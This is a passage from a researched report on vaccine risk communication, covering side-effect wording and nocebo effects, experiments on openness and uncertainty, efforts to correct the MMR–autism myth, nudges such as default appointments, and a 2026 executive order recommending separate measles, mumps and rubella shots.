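The error for "rare" was the smallest in percentage points but the largest in proportion. "Rare" officially means at most 0.1%, but people who read the word gave estimates 10 percentage points higher than people who saw a number. In everyday speech, "common" suggests something that happens to a much larger share of people than 1 in 50.

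People who were given numbers still overestimated the risk, and in the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% gave the figure they had just been shown. But they were more satisfied with the leaflet and more willing to take the drug, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for "common" side effects and 0.4 for "rare" ones. The trials did not measure real decisions beyond the leaflet, and two British groups ran all of them.

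In the COVID-19 trial, the verbal label that made people more willing to be vaccinated stood beside a number and expressed a judgement of the risk. The official words replaced the number and described a frequency, so these results do not necessarily conflict with that trial. European guidelines now recommend putting an official word next to a number in package leaflets, but this may undo some of the number's benefit. One trial in the review found signs of such an effect.

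Writers can also give the share of people who don't get a side effect instead of the share who do. Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, asked 244 people how likely they thought they were to have a side effect from each of four fictional medicines. For a flu vaccine that causes fever, some read that 1 in 10 people get a fever and others that 9 in 10 do not. The rest read the same figures as percentages. People thought side effects were more likely when they read the share who get them, and when they read counts rather than percentages. Both effects were moderate for the vaccine, weaker for a side effect with a 1 in 1,000 chance and undetectable at 1 in 10,000, perhaps because participants could answer only in whole percentages.

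*Positive Attribute Framing Increases COVID-19 Booster Vaccine Intention for Unfamiliar Vaccines* reports a trial that used real leaflets for three boosters and told some readers how many people were unaffected by each side effect. This raised their intention to get vaccines they did not already know. Such framing may have less effect on someone who has already had a vaccine or read about its link to blood clots.

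### Symptoms that come from expectation

Wording might also change how people feel after vaccination. In the *nocebo effect*, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect, people who expect a symptom notice or develop it even though the treatment did not cause it. The meta-analysis *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* links this effect especially to headache and fatigue, which many participants reported after an injection that contained no vaccine. Expectation cannot explain the clots themselves, which doctors could see on scans.

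After German media covered clots in the brain following vaccination, a university hospital saw a surge in emergency visits for headache. *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* attributes part of the surge to the nocebo effect. But some patients with an ordinary headache may have gone to hospital simply because they had understood the official warning to seek help if they had symptoms. Headache is a common reaction to vaccination and can also be a symptom of a clot in the brain.

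If lower expectations led to fewer symptoms, wording such as "9 in 10 do not" could reduce side effects as well as being more persuasive. Kube and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with a drug-free cream that they described as a painkiller. They told 179 people that itching was a possible side effect, worded as 1 in 4 who get it, 3 in 4 who do not, or the equivalent percentages. Shortly afterwards, 11% reported any itch, and the wording made no difference. In a further experiment with 110 people, they raised the stated chance to 60% and added a group that heard nothing about itching. People who had heard the warning expected more itching (average estimates of 42% and 51%, against 25% for those who had not), but they did not report more of it.

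The warning therefore changed people's expectations but not the symptoms they felt. Because the experiments produced no nocebo effect, they cannot rule out that framing matters when one occurs. Some earlier studies had found fewer symptoms after positive framing, and others had mixed results.

Not mentioning side effects would also lower expectations of them, but the placebo meta-analysis describes this as unethical and instead suggests telling people about the nocebo effect. Another option is to mention the treatment's benefit at the same time. *Avoidance of nocebo effects by coincident naming of treatment benefits* reports that this prevented a nocebo effect in an experiment that used a dynamometer, a device that measures muscle strength.

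## Telling people about vaccine drawbacks: experiments on openness and reassurance

After European regulators named the AstraZeneca vaccine's worst side effect, some people switched to a different vaccine. An official who played the side effect down might have kept more of them willing to take it, but could have lost their trust once they found out. Researchers began running experiments on this dilemma while COVID-19 vaccines were still in trials.

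### Vague, favourable and unfavourable messages

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, ran experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their predictions and planned analysis in advance and could not pick out the most flattering result afterwards. Participants read about an invented COVID-19 vaccine in one of several versions:

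- *Vague and reassuring.* The vaccine was "sufficiently effective" or had "acceptable" side effects, in the wording quoted by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*.
- *Open and favourable.* The message gave good news in concrete terms, such as an efficacy of 70% and serious side effects in 1 person in 10,000.
- *Open and unfavourable.* The vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

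The favourable facts increased support for the vaccine. The unfavourable facts made people less willing to have it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, the unfavourable facts reduced people's willingness barely more than the vague message did.

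When a vaccine has real drawbacks, openness about them reduces acceptance somewhat, while vagueness reduces trust without increasing acceptance. Michael Bang Petersen, the political scientist who led the study, thinks that people who read a vague message suspect that someone is misleading them. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, he argues that people who hesitate after reading unfavourable facts have reasons for doing so, so officials can still explain to them why the vaccine is worth having. That is plausible, but the study measured reactions to a single message and doesn't show whether a follow-up would persuade them.

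### Real trial results

Petersen and colleagues invented their vaccine, so they could choose how bad to make it. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, a study by University of Cambridge researchers, instead used figures from the trial of Moderna's vaccine, without naming the vaccine. In January 2021 the researchers gave 2,097 British adults one of four texts or no text. One text was a facts box. Another, a set of questions and answers from the EMA's website, described side effects less precisely. The other two explained how regulators approve vaccines and how vaccines work.

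| Text | Would accept a vaccine | Estimated mild or moderate side effects per 10,000 vaccinated | Felt informed (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 1,783 | 3.94 |
| Facts box | 84.4% | 2,664 | 4.21 |
| Questions and answers | 84.7% | 1,518 | 4.28 |
| Approval process | 87.6% | 1,704 | 4.05 |
| How vaccines work | 82.9% | 1,920 | 4.04 |

The differences in acceptance could be due to chance. None of the texts changed how effective people thought the vaccines were or how much they worried about side effects. People who read the facts box gave higher estimates of mild side effects, and those who read either the facts box or the questions and answers felt better informed.

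These results suggest that openness does little harm, but many readers may not have absorbed the figures. The box showed that 90% of vaccinated people under 65 had pain at the injection site, yet its readers put the rate of mild or moderate side effects at about 27% on average. It also gave an efficacy of 95.5% for that age group, but the average estimate for the best available vaccine was between 75% and 78% in every experimental group. The researchers suggest that people may have discounted the figure because they doubted the evidence. With about 420 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a drop of a few percentage points in acceptance.

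Their second experiment, with 2,217 people, tested messages modelled on British health agencies' web pages and tweets. Some described the vaccines simply as safe and effective, while others added that their effectiveness was uncertain and that vaccinated people still had to take precautions. None of the messages changed people's willingness to be vaccinated. Those who read the long version without caveats rated the vaccines as more effective than people who read a cautious version or nothing, but again the reassurance did not make them more willing to be vaccinated.

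The size of the drawbacks probably explains most of the conflict between the Cambridge results and the fall in acceptance that Petersen and colleagues found. People have reason to hesitate over a vaccine that is worse than a flu vaccine, but a sore arm is little reason to hesitate over one that prevents 19 cases in 20. The timing and the sample may also have mattered, because Britain was already vaccinating people by January 2021 and most of the participants had probably made up their minds. The comparisons also differed. The Cambridge researchers noted that an early version of the Danish and American study had no group that read nothing, so it could show which message did better but not whether any of them changed acceptance. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The Cambridge texts also named no source, so the experiment could not test whether it matters who delivers the message.

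### Readers who already doubt the vaccine

People can react to a message in opposite ways that an average does not show. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) wrote a balanced version of a National Health Service website text that encouraged vaccination. It presented vaccination as a personal choice, gave the efficacy and the frequency of side effects, stated what was uncertain and corrected likely misunderstandings. In April 2021 they tested the texts on British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine.

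On average, readers trusted the two versions about equally (5.39 out of 7 for the balanced text and 5.28 for the persuasive one), and their intentions did not differ. But people who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, and it made them less angry and less inclined to mentally argue with it. Only the most convinced 14% found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar pattern for uncertainty, that admitting it lowers people's trust more when the evidence better fits what they already believe.

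Campaigns for hesitant people therefore have the most to gain from a balanced text, though in this trial the text increased trust but not willingness to be vaccinated.

### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

Being open also means admitting what nobody yet knows, and the way officials phrase this affects how people respond. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text containing an official estimate, such as that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some read only the estimate. Others also read a range, for example from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

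| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust with the range could be due to chance, but the drop with the words could not. A range shows readers that the estimate could be out by about 5% either way, whereas "somewhat" leaves them to guess how far out it could be. It is also reasonable to trust an uncertain number less than an exact one. The greater worry is that people will trust the source less for admitting the uncertainty, and the evidence on that is less consistent. When the researchers repeated the unemployment experiment, the words again lowered trust in the number but not in the writers.

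Statistics about COVID-19 produced much the same pattern. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that, in research with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries, giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figures but not in their source, while vague words lowered trust in both. But in the paper itself, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, the vague words lowered trust in the source in only one of two studies.

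*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of them, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the experiments used fictitious communicators, so they reveal little about how communicating uncertainty affects trust in an agency that people already like or dislike.

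The kind of uncertainty may also matter. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covers 43 articles. In these studies, admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, and reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12. Both effects are tiny, but the pill scare of 1995 involved the kind that lowered credibility, because Walter Spitzer and the government's advisers contradicted each other in public.

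Ranges have an advantage over words, but the 2025 Making Numbers Meaningful review found too little evidence to judge whether using percentages, counts or graphs affects trust.

### When the first estimate turns out wrong

Petersen claims that openness "ensures long-term trust", but his experiments measured reactions to a single message. Three other experiments come closer to testing the claim, because their participants received bad news after the first announcement.

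In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half heard that it was 60% effective. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. The two groups were equally trusting of the representative and equally willing to be vaccinated. They then imagined reading, a week later, that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but by about a third of a standard deviation more among those who had heard the confident announcement. That announcement also included a promise that restrictions would end, while the other expressed only a hope that they would, so the broken promise may have mattered as much as the missing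 range.

In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 British adults an estimate of an invented vaccine's effectiveness or safety. The estimate was the same with or without a range, and some of those who saw a range also read why an exact figure was impossible. The ranges did not make people less willing to be vaccinated. The participants then read an update at the pessimistic end of the range. When it concerned effectiveness, those who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen a single figure. When it concerned serious side effects, which rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The explanation brought no clear extra benefit, and on safety it made the vaccine seem slightly more dangerous at first.

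Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, measured trust in the communicator instead. Their 800 participants read that a fictitious health authority had found no link between a new vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle, and that later evidence overturned this finding. In some versions the authority had admitted uncertainty, either without explanation or with a reason, such as the small number of people vaccinated so far. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), which interviewed Dries, the admission reduced the loss of trust, and giving a reason for the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust.

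These experiments support the modest claim that stating a range does little harm and makes a later correction less damaging. They don't show that openness builds trust over months or years. Batteux and colleagues' participants only imagined that a week had passed. Stedtnitz and colleagues put only a few questions about age and background between their two announcements, and acknowledge that the ideal study would track people while real information emerged. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), Gretton and Mastroianni, who work for the Canadian government, knew of no research on whether repeatedly admitting uncertainty over time affects trust.

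The long-term benefit of openness is still a prediction, and evidence from the pandemic can't confirm it. About a third of the hesitant Germans whom Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed said that official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines, but they were recalling changes over three years. *Breaking Trust*, a review of American officials' statements, blames repeated breaches of the rules of risk communication for the public's loss of confidence, but there was no way to observe how trust would have developed if officials had followed the rules.

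### Doubt that the evidence does not support

In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism under pressure from the Trump administration. The agency had previously said there was no link, as a large body of research shows. It then said that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of one.

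Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and three colleagues tested the change for *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). They assigned 2,989 American adults to read the old wording, the new wording or neither. Those who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get them, according to BNITM's *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*. They also trusted the CDC less and agreed more with arguments typical of science denial, such as demands for impossible standards of proof. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the effect was similar across political affiliations.

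This seems to conflict with the experiments in which admitting uncertainty did no harm, but in those the uncertainty was real, or at least part of the story, while the CDC's new wording suggested far more doubt than the evidence warrants. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) does not argue against openness, but recommends that officials express uncertainty in proportion to the whole body of research.

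The new page also differed in stating that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, an accusation that could by itself lower trust in them. The experiment therefore shows the page's effect on its readers, but not how much of that effect came from the uncertainty.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In most of these experiments, researchers count a rise in trust as a success. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should instead be for people to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. In her view, an institution that wants trust should first be trustworthy and then give people the means to check that it is. She also considers deception a greater threat to trust than secrecy.

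Kerr and colleagues likewise want people to trust a source as much as it deserves. Efficacy figures, side effects and the quality of the evidence are useful in a leaflet partly because they help readers judge how much to rely on it.

On this view, the lower trust that followed vague reassurance was a sensible reaction, since the message gave readers nothing to check. Falling trust in the CDC can be sensible too. As the agency changed its statements, Americans moved their trust on important questions to other organisations, according to surveys that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the centre that ran the surveys, took this as a sign that people were paying attention. But state and local health agencies lost trust as well. In a poll published by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, trust in state agencies fell from 80% to 66% between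 2025 and 2026, and trust in local ones from 82% to 70%. Trust in the CDC stood at 50%.

A message can also persuade people who don't particularly trust it. In a second trial, Kerr and colleagues compared persuasive and balanced texts about a new nuclear power station. Readers found the persuasive text less trustworthy, but it left them with significantly stronger support for nuclear power than the balanced one did.

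### Informing and persuading when refusal endangers others

Some people argue from medical consent that authorities should inform people about vaccines and let them choose. Vaccination is a medical procedure on a healthy person, who bears its side effects, and doctors often have a legal duty to explain the risks and benefits. On this view, whether people understand the evidence matters more than what they decide. This argument for openness therefore does not depend on the experiments, and a fall in uptake after honest information would not count against it.

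Those who defend persuasion point out that someone who refuses a vaccine against an infectious disease may pass the disease on to a baby who is too young to be vaccinated and had no say in the decision. Some countries make vaccines compulsory for this reason, and a one-sided leaflet seems milder than compulsion. Osman and colleagues, quoted by van der Bles and colleagues, argue more generally that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good".

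The comparison with compulsion is weaker than it looks. People know when the state overrides their choice by law, and they can contest it, but readers of a leaflet that omits a serious side effect don't know that anyone has steered them.

The argument that officials may leave out a vaccine's uncertainties to protect other people also depends on how well the vaccine stops transmission. This was still largely unknown for COVID-19 when the Cambridge researchers ran their experiments in early 2021, so an official who made the argument then would have been relying on one of the uncertainties being left out.

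A doctor trying to persuade people to get vaccinated can recommend the vaccine, explain that it protects others and still describe its side effects. Böhm similarly urges authorities to accompany any statement of uncertainty with a clear recommendation. Petersen and colleagues' results suggest that openness itself persuades people when the facts are favourable, as they were for most COVID-19 vaccines.

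The disagreement is hardest to settle when a vaccine has a serious drawback, refusal endangers others and there is no better vaccine to offer. Defenders of silence would then need evidence that it keeps more people willing to be vaccinated. The nuclear power trial shows that one-sided messages can sway opinion, but for vaccines neither vague reassurance nor the health service's persuasive text made people more willing than the alternatives did. The drawback would also have to stay secret, and Stedtnitz and colleagues argue that no democratic government can contain the news once side effects appear.

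## Correcting the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism

Officials can openly describe a vaccine's real drawbacks, but when people believe in one that doesn't exist, officials have to correct that belief or find another way to keep people vaccinating. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet*, based on 12 children, that suggested a link between autism and MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, and a later investigation judged it fraudulent.

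Large studies have found no link. The largest, by Hviid and colleagues (2019), followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who had the MMR vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not (hazard ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02).

### Four messages and 1,759 parents

Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, tested whether health agencies' material could reassure American parents. In June 2011, the parents answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines. About 12 days later, the researchers randomly assigned them to read one of four messages or, as a control, a text about feeding birds. Three of the messages came almost word for word from the CDC.

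- *Correction*: the scientific evidence that MMR does not cause autism.
- *Disease risks*: the symptoms and complications of measles, mumps and rubella.
- *Story*: a mother's account of her baby son's time in hospital with measles.
- *Images*: photographs of a child with each disease.

The table gives odds ratios for each message compared with the bird text. A value of 1 means the message made no difference, a value below 1 means parents gave lower answers on the scale, and a value above 1 means they gave higher ones. Only the values in bold are unlikely to be due to chance.

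| Message | Some vaccines cause autism | MMR is likely to have serious side effects | Would give MMR to a future child, all parents | The same, third of parents least favourable to vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | **0.55** | 0.81 | **0.52** | **0.36** |
| Disease risks | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Story | 1.35 | **1.92** | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| Images | **1.47** | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.20 |

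None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate, though the correction reduced the false belief. In the third of parents least favourable to vaccines, an estimated 8.9% strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism after reading the bird text, compared with 5.1% after the correction. But the share of this group who were "very likely" to give a future child MMR was also lower after the correction, at 45% compared with 70%. Among the other two thirds, the correction had no clear effect on parents' intention to vaccinate.

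The messages about the diseases did no better. In the least favourable third, the photographs raised the share who strongly agreed that vaccines cause autism to 12.6%, although the photographs did not concern autism. The mother's story raised the share who thought serious side effects very likely from 7.7% to 13.8%. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that frightening material makes people more alert to danger in general, including from the vaccine.

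The researchers suggest that intention to vaccinate fell among wary parents because they accepted the correction but then thought of other objections to defend their attitude. This is a guess, because the researchers did not ask parents what they were thinking. They had predicted this fall, which makes a fluke less likely, but they had also predicted that the correction would strengthen the false belief, when in fact it weakened it.

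The trial measured intentions straight after the reading and did not name the CDC as the source. The 678 "least favourable" parents, roughly 135 in each of the five groups, were on average neutral towards vaccination rather than opposed to it, scoring 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of those who read about birds still planned to vaccinate.

### What became of the backfire effect

Journalists and health workers took the trial as proof that correcting myths about vaccines is dangerous. The term *backfire effect* covers two ways a correction can move people away from its goal. It can strengthen the false belief, or it can weaken the belief but still make people less willing to act. Nyhan and colleagues' correction had only the second effect.

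Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017), in *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, gave 585 American parents the same correction or the same bird text. Average intention to vaccinate a future child was almost identical in the two groups, at about 5 out of 6. The correction again did not reduce the belief that the vaccine causes autism, but it slightly reduced the expectation of serious side effects, from 2.38 to 2.15 on a six-point scale. This was a weak test of the original result, because the sample was younger and better educated and only 38 parents had clearly negative attitudes to vaccines. Parents with more negative attitudes were also more likely to drop out.

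Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar result for the flu vaccine in 2015. Correcting the myth that the vaccine can give people flu lowered intention to get vaccinated among those most worried about side effects. Haglin (2017) repeated the experiment in *The limitations of the backfire effect* and found no such drop.

Most studies have not found the other kind of backfire, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, corrected claims on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found that people generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts did not suit their politics. However, *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an experiment on vaccines, had different results. It compared a leaflet of ten myths and facts, including one about MMR and autism, with a graphic comparing the problems caused by measles and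 by the vaccine, and with photographs of sick children. The researchers tested people's beliefs immediately and a week later, and concluded that these strategies were ineffective and often counterproductive. The experiment was small, though, and larger ones on corrections have seldom found the same.

In 2021 Nyhan himself wrote in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that backfire effects are extremely rare. He thinks the greater problem is that the benefits of a correction fade. The 2014 result may still hold for some wary parents, since no large trial has repeated it with enough of them to tell. Doctors should not avoid correcting the autism claim for fear of making things worse, but they should not expect the correction alone to get a child vaccinated.

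### Showing the disease and rebutting the critic

In *Countering antivaccination attitudes* (2015), Horne, Powell and colleagues randomly assigned adults recruited online to read about the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, to read a correction of the autism claim, or to read something unrelated. Attitudes to vaccination improved more in the first group than in the other two, and the correction did no better than the unrelated text.

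Horne and colleagues combined a mother's account, photographs and warnings, which Nyhan and colleagues had tested one at a time. They also measured general attitudes to vaccines, whereas Nyhan and colleagues had measured the intention to give MMR to a child. Betsch, Korn and Holtmann reanalysed Horne and colleagues' data in a letter, *Don't try to convert the antivaccinators, instead target the fence-sitters*, and found the benefit among people with middling attitudes but not among committed opponents. The 315 participants were too few to settle how the effect differs between these groups.

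*The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* reports a larger experiment, which also gives little support for using stories. Researchers showed 2,345 Americans news clips about MMR from the 2019 measles outbreak. Some clips contained a parent's story of a child's bad reaction to the vaccine, an expert's account of the evidence, a story from parents who favour the vaccine, or a combination. The expert's account lowered people's perception of the vaccine's risk by 0.17 points, a small effect. The story of the bad reaction did not change people's views on its own, though there were some signs that it weakened the expert's message.

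Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, studied debates in which someone argues against the science in front of an audience. Suppose the critic says that a vaccine must be 100% safe before anyone should have it. An advocate can *rebut the topic* by giving the evidence that the vaccine is very safe, or *rebut the technique* by pointing out that the critic demands something no medicine could achieve. In six experiments with 1,773 people, mostly about vaccination, the critic did the most damage to the audience's attitudes and intentions when the advocate did not reply. Both kinds of rebuttal reduced the damage, and combining them gave no clear extra benefit. The researchers found no backfire, even among groups they expected to be vulnerable to it.

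A rebuttal therefore limits the harm done by a critic people have just heard. The experiments did not test whether rebuttals would change the mind of a parent who has believed the claim for years.

### Conversations

*Motivational interviewing* is a method that therapists first developed for people with drinking problems. The professional asks open questions, listens, and offers information only with the person's permission, so that people find their own reasons to change. Gagneur and colleagues (2018) tested it on a maternity ward in Quebec, where new mothers had a session of about 20 minutes on vaccination. The share of their babies who were up to date with their vaccines was 3.2 percentage points higher than in a comparison group at three months, and 7.3 points higher at seven months. The study measured behaviour, but it was not randomised, so the two groups of families may have differed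 in other ways.

Holford, Schmid and colleagues (2024) developed a shorter method that includes a correction, the *empathetic refutational interview*. The doctor asks about the parent's or patient's concern, acknowledges whatever is reasonable in it, explains what is wrong with the argument, and then gives the facts about the vaccine. The doctor might tell a mother worried about autism that wanting to protect her child makes sense and that many parents have heard the claim, before explaining how the 1998 paper came to be retracted.

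In four randomised experiments, hesitant people reacted better to a doctor who acknowledged the concern and then refuted it than to one who only gave the facts. The experiments used hypothetical consultations and measured reactions and intentions. The method takes longer than handing out a leaflet, and a doctor with a few minutes per patient may not get through all four steps.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested AI chatbots with 930 parents in the US, Canada and the UK who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine. The study randomly assigned parents to a chatbot conversation of about three minutes, official public health material, or no message. Talking to a chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points out of 100 compared with no message. The official material did at least as well, and significantly better than a chatbot instructed to give short, conversational replies.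 The chatbots' effect had faded after 15 days, while the official material's effect was still detectable at 45 days.

A trial in China by Hou and colleagues (2025) did measure behaviour, among 2,671 parents of schoolgirls. Of the parents given access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, 7.1% had their daughters vaccinated against HPV or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those without it. The comparison group received nothing extra, so the trial doesn't show whether a leaflet would have worked as well. Neither trial concerned MMR or autism.

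### Raising uptake without changing beliefs

Many children miss vaccines because a parent forgot, was busy or never got round to booking. Correcting a false belief does not help these families, because the parents already intend to vaccinate. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2017) concluded in their review, *Increasing Vaccination*, that few randomised trials had raised uptake by changing what people think and feel, and that methods acting directly on behaviour had the best record.

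Reminders are the simplest approach. A 2018 Cochrane review pooled 55 studies and found that letters, calls and text messages raised the share of people vaccinated by about 8 percentage points, but results vary. *A Rapid Systematic Review of Public Responses to Health Messages Encouraging Vaccination* describes an English trial of text messages for flu vaccination in which uptake was 52.4% with the messages and 50.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

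*Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai et al., 2021) compared a reminder with persuasion among patients of a Californian health system who had just become eligible for the vaccine. A text message with a booking link raised vaccination by 3.6 percentage points within four weeks. Some patients also received a video meant to reduce their hesitancy, which had no detectable additional effect.

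With a *default appointment*, people don't have to book. Chapman, Li and colleagues (2010) wrote to 478 university employees about free flu vaccination. Half received an appointment that they could change or cancel, and the other half received a link to book their own. The vaccination rate was 45% among those given an appointment and 33% among those given a link.

Doctors can also set a default by how they raise the subject. A *presumptive* recommendation treats vaccination as the normal next step ("She's due for her MMR today"), while a *participatory* one asks what the parent would like to do. Opel and colleagues (2013) filmed 111 consultations and found that 26% of parents resisted after a presumptive opening and 83% after a participatory one. Doctors may have chosen the participatory opening when they expected resistance, so the wording probably explains only part of the gap.

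A randomised trial by Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2017), *Announcements Versus Conversations to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage*, avoids this problem. The researchers trained staff at some North Carolina clinics to announce that a child was due for vaccines, and staff at others to begin an open discussion. After six months, HPV vaccination coverage among 11- and 12-year-olds had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the announcement clinics than in clinics without training. Coverage in the conversation clinics had not risen more than in the untrained clinics.

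The two approaches can also be combined. Dempsey and colleagues (2018) trained staff in American medical practices to start with a presumptive recommendation and to turn to motivational interviewing if the parent resisted. The practices also received a fact sheet, a website and other aids. The share of teenagers starting the HPV vaccine rose by 9.5 percentage points more than in the comparison practices. Because the practices received everything at once, it is unclear how much the interviewing contributed.

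These trials concerned flu, HPV and COVID-19 vaccines, about which many people are undecided or indifferent. A parent who is convinced that MMR causes autism would probably cancel a default appointment, and a reminder might only annoy them. The methods also don't improve understanding. A parent who agrees because the doctor assumed agreement has not made an informed choice, and Opel and colleagues found in a later paper that parents gave lower ratings to consultations with a presumptive opening. This objection is weaker if the doctor goes on to answer questions and accepts a refusal.

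### Who believes the claim in 2026

KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, asked 2,480 adults in May 2026 about four false vaccine claims. Two thirds had heard that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism, more than had heard any of the other three. Fewer than one in ten said this claim was definitely true, and at least half said it was "probably" true or "probably" false. Belief in it has not changed notably since KFF began asking in 2023.

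Among parents of children under 18, 36% thought the claim was definitely or probably true. That included 57% of parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine and 30% of those whose children were up to date. The difference remained after KFF controlled for age, education and political party. This doesn't prove that the belief led parents to skip vaccines, since parents who missed them for other reasons may use the claim as a justification. Some parents who leaned towards the claim still kept their children up to date.

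Doctors may have more success with parents who are unsure than with those who are firmly convinced. Of the parents who had skipped or delayed vaccines, 45% gave a mixture of true and false answers across the four claims and were often unsure. They resemble the people with moderate attitudes whom Betsch and colleagues thought it best to address.

People who sought health information online were more likely to believe the claim. Of adults who used social media for health advice at least weekly, 37% thought it definitely or probably true, compared with 16% of those who never did. The figures for AI chatbots were 35% and 20%. A poll can't establish whether the chatbots misled people or whether people inclined to doubt vaccines were more likely to consult them. In the trials, however, chatbots made parents more willing to vaccinate.

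### The order to split MMR

On 10 August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that still recommended vaccinating every child against measles, mumps and rubella, but with three separate shots once such products are available in the US. The order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), also recommends giving children all their vaccines at separate visits as far as feasible. It doesn't mention autism. Its stated aims are to align American recommendations with scientific evidence and the practice of comparable countries, and to give parents more choice. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), similarly justifies the split as offering more options on timing and frequency.

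At the signing, the president gave other reasons, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Signs an Executive Order on Vaccination Schedules* (2026). He said the recommendations had to do with "many subjects, but including autism in particular", and that the three vaccines might be "quite lethal" when given together but appeared not to be when given separately. He conceded that the cause of autism was not known, but argued that diagnoses had risen as children received more vaccines. That correlation is weak evidence that vaccines cause autism, and doctors now diagnose autism under much broader criteria than in the 1970s.

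Japan stopped using MMR in 1993 and went back to separate vaccines, which made it possible to test whether MMR causes autism. In *No effect of MMR withdrawal on the incidence of autism*, Honda, Shimizu and Rutter (2005) counted autism diagnoses among children in part of Yokohama. The number of diagnoses kept rising, and rose most among children born from 1993 onwards, none of whom had received MMR.

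The comparison with other countries also supports the order less than it seems to. An official at the signing praised Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Portugal for vaccinating more than 90% of children against measles without compulsion, but all four give the combined vaccine. The proposal for single vaccines is closer to the one Wakefield made to reporters when his paper appeared. MMR uptake among two-year-olds in England, which was about 92% in the mid-1990s, then fell to 80% in 2003–04.

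The order will probably change little in the short term. A president's order cannot by itself change the federal vaccine schedule, and in March a judge blocked an earlier attempt by the CDC to cut it (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*). Separate vaccines for children are not available in the US, and their manufacturer, Merck, has said it could take up to ten years to bring them to market, according to *President's Executive Order seeks to overhaul childhood vaccines*, a notice from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. The order also commits to keeping combined vaccines available.

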